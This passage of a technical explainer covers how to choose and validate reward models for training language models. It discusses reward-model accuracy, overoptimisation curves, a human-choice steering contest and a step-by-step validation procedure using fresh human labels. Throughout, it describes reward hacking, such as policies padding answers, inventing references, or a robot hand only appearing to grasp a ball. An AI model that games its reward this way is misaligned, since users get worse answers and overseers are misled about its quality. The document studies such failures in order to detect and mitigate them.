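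The reasons a reward model writes may not determine its choice. Most reward models give no reasons, so a team using one needs another way to look for shortcuts, such as adding a bulleted list to the worse answer in each pair and counting how often the model changes its choice.

### Who decides which policy is better

All these studies need some way to rank the finished policies, and none of the six in the table asked people to compare them.

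| Study | Reward models | How policies used them | What counted as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N, PPO | A higher score from another reward model |
| Razin and colleagues | 6, then 4 public ones | Reinforcement learning | A higher score from another reward model |
| Malik and colleagues | 113, then 17 | Best-of-16, then PPO | Higher scores on seven, then nine, benchmarks |
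| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Best-of-64, PPO | More correct answers in maths |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Higher scores on eight benchmarks |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16, PPO | A higher rating from a language model that knew the user's criteria |

Using another reward model as the true reward allows exact measurement, but that model has flaws of its own. If it scores long answers too highly, a policy that learns to pad its answers will count as better. The ten reward models that Wen and colleagues used started from the same network and learned from overlapping labels, so they probably shared many mistakes. Their accuracy may therefore have predicted the policies' results better than it would have if people had judged the policies.

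Correct answers in maths are a more objective standard, but they measure only one skill, and a policy can get better at maths while becoming more flattering or less honest. The choice of benchmark can also reverse the conclusion. The best policy in the *R-Align* experiments averaged 7.8 points more than the starting policy across all eight benchmarks, but 0.9 points less on the four tests of maths, science and coding, which have checkable answers. The gains came from conversation benchmarks that use a language model to mark the answers. On Arena-Hard, for example, the score rose from 26.5 to 60.2. The answers may have become much more helpful, or they may just have suited the model that marked them.

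Checking a language-model judge against people helps only if the comparisons are hard enough. Ma and colleagues' judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of their benchmark pairs. But the two answers in each pair differ sharply by design, and people rated them 0.97 and 0.12 out of 1 on average. The judge rated the policies' answers between 0.08 and 0.33 on average. Agreement on such easy pairs doesn't show that the judge can rank a set of mostly poor answers.

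Human judges wouldn't entirely solve the problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that if human approval is both the training signal and the test, failures in the two will be correlated. For example, raters who miss errors in long answers may also approve of a policy that has learned to write long answers with errors, so their approval doesn't prove that the policy serves them better.

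### Using accuracy to choose a reward model

Accuracy is still a good way to reject bad reward models. All three reward models that scored 42 or less on RewardBench 2 produced worse policies than the nine Tulu-based models trained on similar prompts. Accuracy is also a sensible main criterion for best-of-N sampling, provided the test uses the right kind of prompts and N isn't enormous. In reinforcement learning, accurate reward models have another advantage, which may not show up in short training runs. Razin and colleagues found that they usually reached a given level of true reward with less change to the policy, which gives the policy fewer opportunities to exploit their mistakes.

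A difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy between decent reward models is weak evidence about which will train the better policy. Before choosing, a team can test accuracy on answers from its own starting policy, with perhaps 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts. It can also use these samples to estimate reward variance, once it has put the reward models on a common scale. If a reward model gives nearly identical scores to all 16 answers on many prompts, the team should check whether raters also find those answers hard to separate. If so, those prompts are of little use for training; otherwise, the reward model is missing a difference that raters can see.

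The rater model can also affect these results because it influences how far apart the rewards are. Allowing for 10% random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, increases the inferred difference in reward by 29% when raters split 90–10, but by only 11% when they split 60–40. After the rewards are rescaled to a common scale, answers of similar quality have rewards that are closer together than under the plain Bradley-Terry model. A policy whose answers are all similar in quality might then learn more slowly, even though both rater models rank the answers the same way.

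The studies above don't directly test whether a rater model with a lower log loss leads to a better policy. Wen, Razin, Malik and their colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model for all the reward models they trained from labels, and varied other things such as the training data. Their results do give reason not to rely on accuracy. To isolate the effect of the rater model, a team would have to keep the labels, network and starting policy fixed, train one reward model under each rater model, and compare the policies they produce.

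## Checking a rater model after optimising against it

Reinforcement learning can turn a reward model's rare mistake into a policy's usual behaviour, as with the chatbot that invented references. Best-of-N sampling can do the same when the mistake is less rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a policy that writes each of two reasonable answers 49% of the time and a third answer 2% of the time. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, but a spurious feature gives the third the highest reward, so best-of-64 sampling would return it 73% of the time.

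A team therefore has to test a rater model the way it will be used, by optimising against it and then asking people to judge the result.

### A competition to steer choices

Behavioural scientists have compared models of choice in this way. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a contest in which teams tried to make people favour one of two equally good options. Each participant chose between the options 100 times and saw after each choice whether it had earned a small reward. Every team had to place exactly 25 rewards on each option, so teams could influence people only through the timing of the rewards.

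There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance. A team with a quantitative model of learning can search them by computer for the schedule that the model predicts will work best. Other teams have to rely on psychological principles. For example, because first impressions matter, they might put the target option's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end.

Dan and Loewenstein first simulated people who follow Q-learning, a standard model in which a person keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. The table shows how often these simulated people chose the target option.

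| How the team designed the schedule | Fixed in advance | Adjusted after each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised against Q-learning, the right model | 64% | 70% |
| First impressions | 55% | Not tested |
| Optimised against CATIE, a wrong model | 53% | 52% |

Optimising against the wrong model worked slightly worse than using intuition. Dan and Loewenstein argue that steering is a good way to compare models because it doesn't require choosing a penalty for complexity. A model that fits past choices only because it is flexible does well in this comparison only if the schedule optimised against it works on new people.

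The organisers released data on 400 people for teams to fit their models to, then tested the entries on more than 3,000 others. They gave the better-performing schedules more participants as the test went on. The winner in the track for schedules fixed in advance was based on CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), the wrong model in the simulation. CATIE combines several tendencies, such as repeating the previous choice. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the CATIE schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or on intuition. Ori Plonsky, who designed CATIE with Ido Erev, also worked on the study, but the score depended only on what participants chose.

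*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' report, concludes that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour. RaCaS, an entry in the other track, complicates this conclusion. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, and say they based it on the idea that people like regularity. RaCaS rewarded every second choice of the target option, then every third, and so on, and broke off the pattern when a participant strayed. It mostly placed the other option's rewards on trials where it predicted that the participant would choose the target.

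People chose RaCaS's target 69.8% of the time, a higher rate than any other entry achieved in either track. The two versions of RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule by 2 to 8 percentage points, so that schedule's rate was roughly 65%. RaCaS had an advantage over the fixed schedule because it could adapt to each choice, but it also beat every other entry that could adapt.

The contest supports testing models by optimising against them, but CATIE's win doesn't show that it best predicts ordinary choices. To check whether the models would rank the same way on prediction, researchers would have to score their predictions of choices made under schedules that none of the models had been used to design. RaCaS suggests how a model that predicts well could fail when optimised against. A model that ignores people's liking for patterns loses little accuracy on ordinary data, where rewards seldom form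 a tidy pattern, but an optimiser can produce such patterns on every trial.

### Overoptimisation curves

The same failure occurs in reward learning, where the reward model's score keeps rising as optimisation continues, while true quality rises at first and then falls. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed this with human labels in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising each to a different degree against the same reward model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

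Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curves precisely enough to fit formulas to them. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons it had labelled, then used it to score the policies optimised against those smaller models.

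They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which is the average log of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce its own outputs. For best-of-N sampling, it is ln N − (N − 1)/N. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is

best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β the later damage. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N sampling, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from 60,000 reduces the gain to 0.66. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

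Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in quality. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better on average, but picking higher-scoring answers still improves quality on average. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse among the answers that optimisation favours. For example, longer answers may be better within the range that raters saw, and the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond that range.

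Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more data or a larger network. This somewhat supports choosing models by held-out loss, but all their reward models used the same rater model and learned from the same source of labels.

### Recent measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of labels. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used them to choose from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The plain logarithm fitted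 almost as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy labels. Both fitted far better than a straight line.

Under their theory, the KL divergence a team allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. With ten times as many labels, a team using best-of-N sampling should therefore make N at most about ten times as large. They have not yet tested the rule with human labels or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

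*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own outputs fell towards 50% as training moved the policy away from its starting point. On AlpacaFarm, a test of general instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced a small model's win rate against human-written answers from 37.8% to 26.9%, but on summarisation it raised the win rate of a model of the same size from 27.3% to 66.9%. Other AI models judged the answers in both tests.

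Quality can also fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01, so staying close to the starting policy does not guarantee that quality will hold. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

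Overoptimisation isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model with a reward meant to equal the probability that an answer is correct. Across 25,600 of the model's own answers, the average reward stayed four to six percentage points below true accuracy, and the gap didn't grow. The run lasted only 100 steps and used questions with known answers. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), true quality may rise throughout optimisation, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the reward model's errors lie. A team can't tell from held-out loss which of these will happen.

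### A validation procedure

The tests by Stiennon and colleagues suggest a procedure for choosing between rater models:

1. **Fix the candidates and the decision rule.** For example, the team might adopt a new rater model only if people prefer its policy to the current one at least 53% of the time, and if its predicted win rate is within five points of the observed one.
2. **Score the candidates on sealed labels.** This removes the clearly bad ones cheaply.
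3. **Optimise against each remaining candidate at several strengths.** The prompts, network and starting policy should be the same for all of them. At least one strength should go beyond what the team plans to use, to show how much room there is for error.
4. **Collect fresh labels on the optimised outputs.** Raters compare each one with an output from the starting policy, in random order and without knowing which is which. They should also judge some ordinary pairs, so that the team can tell a change in the outputs from a change in the raters.
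5. **Compare the predicted preferences with the observed ones.** The prediction should come from the whole rater model. If the model says that length sways raters, its predicted win rate has to include that bias even though the reward leaves it out.
6. **Refit or reject the model.** If the team refits it, it has to repeat steps 3 to 5 with new labels.

Suppose one candidate predicts that raters will prefer the optimised output in 80% of 400 comparisons, and they prefer it in 62%. If the labels are independent, the standard error is

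√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400) = 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. The gap of 18 points is more than seven standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The policy is still better than the one it started from, since 62% is well above half, but the model greatly exaggerates the improvement and fails the rule in step 1.

Testing several levels of optimisation shows the level at which problems begin. In this invented example, each row has 400 labels, and the last row is the case above.

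| Best-of-N sampling | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| N = 4 | 62% | 60% |
| N = 16 | 70% | 66% |
| N = 64 | 76% | 65% |
| N = 256 | 80% | 62% |

The gap at N = 64 is 11 points, or more than four standard errors, but the fall in the observed rate from 65% to 62% could easily be luck. A team would need about 4,000 labels at each of those two strengths for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. Comparing predictions with observations therefore gives a much earlier warning than waiting for quality to drop. The team could use this model with N = 16, where the gap is within the team's five-point limit, though it would be wise to confirm that with more labels.

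Temperature scaling won't solve the problem. The log-odds are 1.39 for the predicted 80% and 0.49 for the observed 62%, so a temperature of about 2.8 would roughly correct the average prediction. But it wouldn't change the ranking of answers, so best-of-N sampling would still choose the same ones. In reinforcement learning, smaller rewards would keep the policy closer to its starting point, which may help but wouldn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

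Before deciding whether to refit or reject the model, the team should check whether it still ranks the fresh pairs usefully. If raters prefer the optimised output more often where the model is more confident, new labels may be enough to correct the model. If they prefer it no more often there, the reward is no longer a useful guide to those outputs. The team can also refit every candidate to the same fresh labels. If one rater model then predicts the next round much better than the others, its assumptions about raters are probably part of the reason. If all the candidates fail in the same way, the cause is more likely the reward network or its data.

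Retraining on fresh labels helps less each time. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a fixed amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final true reward, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

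### Cost and cheaper tests

Testing three candidates at four strengths with 400 labels each takes 4,800 labels. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, so the test would add about 7% to the labelling for a project of that size. Training can cost more than the labels, and their larger policy took about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning. A team can avoid most of this training by testing checkpoints from one run per candidate instead of training separately for each strength. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, stopping early had much the same effect on true reward as a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

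Best-of-N sampling takes even less compute because it needs no policy training. The team generates 256 answers to each prompt once, then uses each candidate to select from those same answers at every value of N. If two candidates select the same answer, the team labels it only once. The team can also use these answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a penalty, by giving higher-scoring answers more weight instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Aouad and colleagues used this method as a check and found the same pattern.

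Best-of-N sampling is limited because it can't move very far from the starting policy. Even with 60,000 answers per prompt, the KL divergence is only about 10. In one of the summarisation experiments by Ono and colleagues, true reward under reinforcement learning peaked at a KL divergence of around 100, and Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy to 250. Reaching 100 by best-of-N sampling would take more than 10⁴³ answers. KL divergence is an inexact measure of how hard a method exploits a reward model, since reinforcement learning moves further from the starting policy for the same improvement, but no practical N will reproduce a long training run. The two methods can also rank reward models differently. Malik and colleagues' reward models built from Llama Instruct did best in best-of-16 sampling but poorly in PPO. A bad best-of-N result is a good reason to reject a candidate, but a candidate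 that passes still needs a test with reinforcement learning if that is how the team will use it.

Another substitute is to have a larger reward model or a language model judge the optimised outputs. This works for finding the optimisation strengths at which candidates start to differ, so the team can use its human labels there. It can't replace those labels, because the judge may share the candidates' mistakes.

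### When raters share the blind spot

Fresh labels can't reveal errors that raters keep missing, so the predicted and observed win rates can both be 80% even if the policy has got worse. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. They note that their own experiments treat the labels as the truth, so they can't capture this kind of failure.

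Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which labellers rated summaries highly that the researchers thought were fairly poor. In their own project, they gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and kept checking that labellers and researchers agreed. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. This agreement is reassuring for short summaries, which a researcher can check by reading the original post, but it would not reveal errors that both groups miss.

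A model that predicted people's choices perfectly would pass every step of the procedure above, even if those choices served their interests poorly. In the steering contest, for example, people chose RaCaS's target option twice as often as the other, although both held the same number of rewards. They earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random, and those who divided their choices more evenly earned more.

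A team can look for a shared blind spot by having some of the optimised outputs judged by a method that doesn't rely on the same impressions. For 100 of the 400 comparisons, it could pay specialists to check every claim, run any code and then choose. If ordinary raters prefer the optimised output in 62 of these comparisons and the specialists in only 40, retraining on more ordinary labels will probably make the policy worse. With only 100 comparisons, the specialists' figure has a standard error of about five points, so this check will detect only large problems. It will also miss any error that the specialists can't see. The team can also follow up with users, for instance by asking a week later whether the advice worked.
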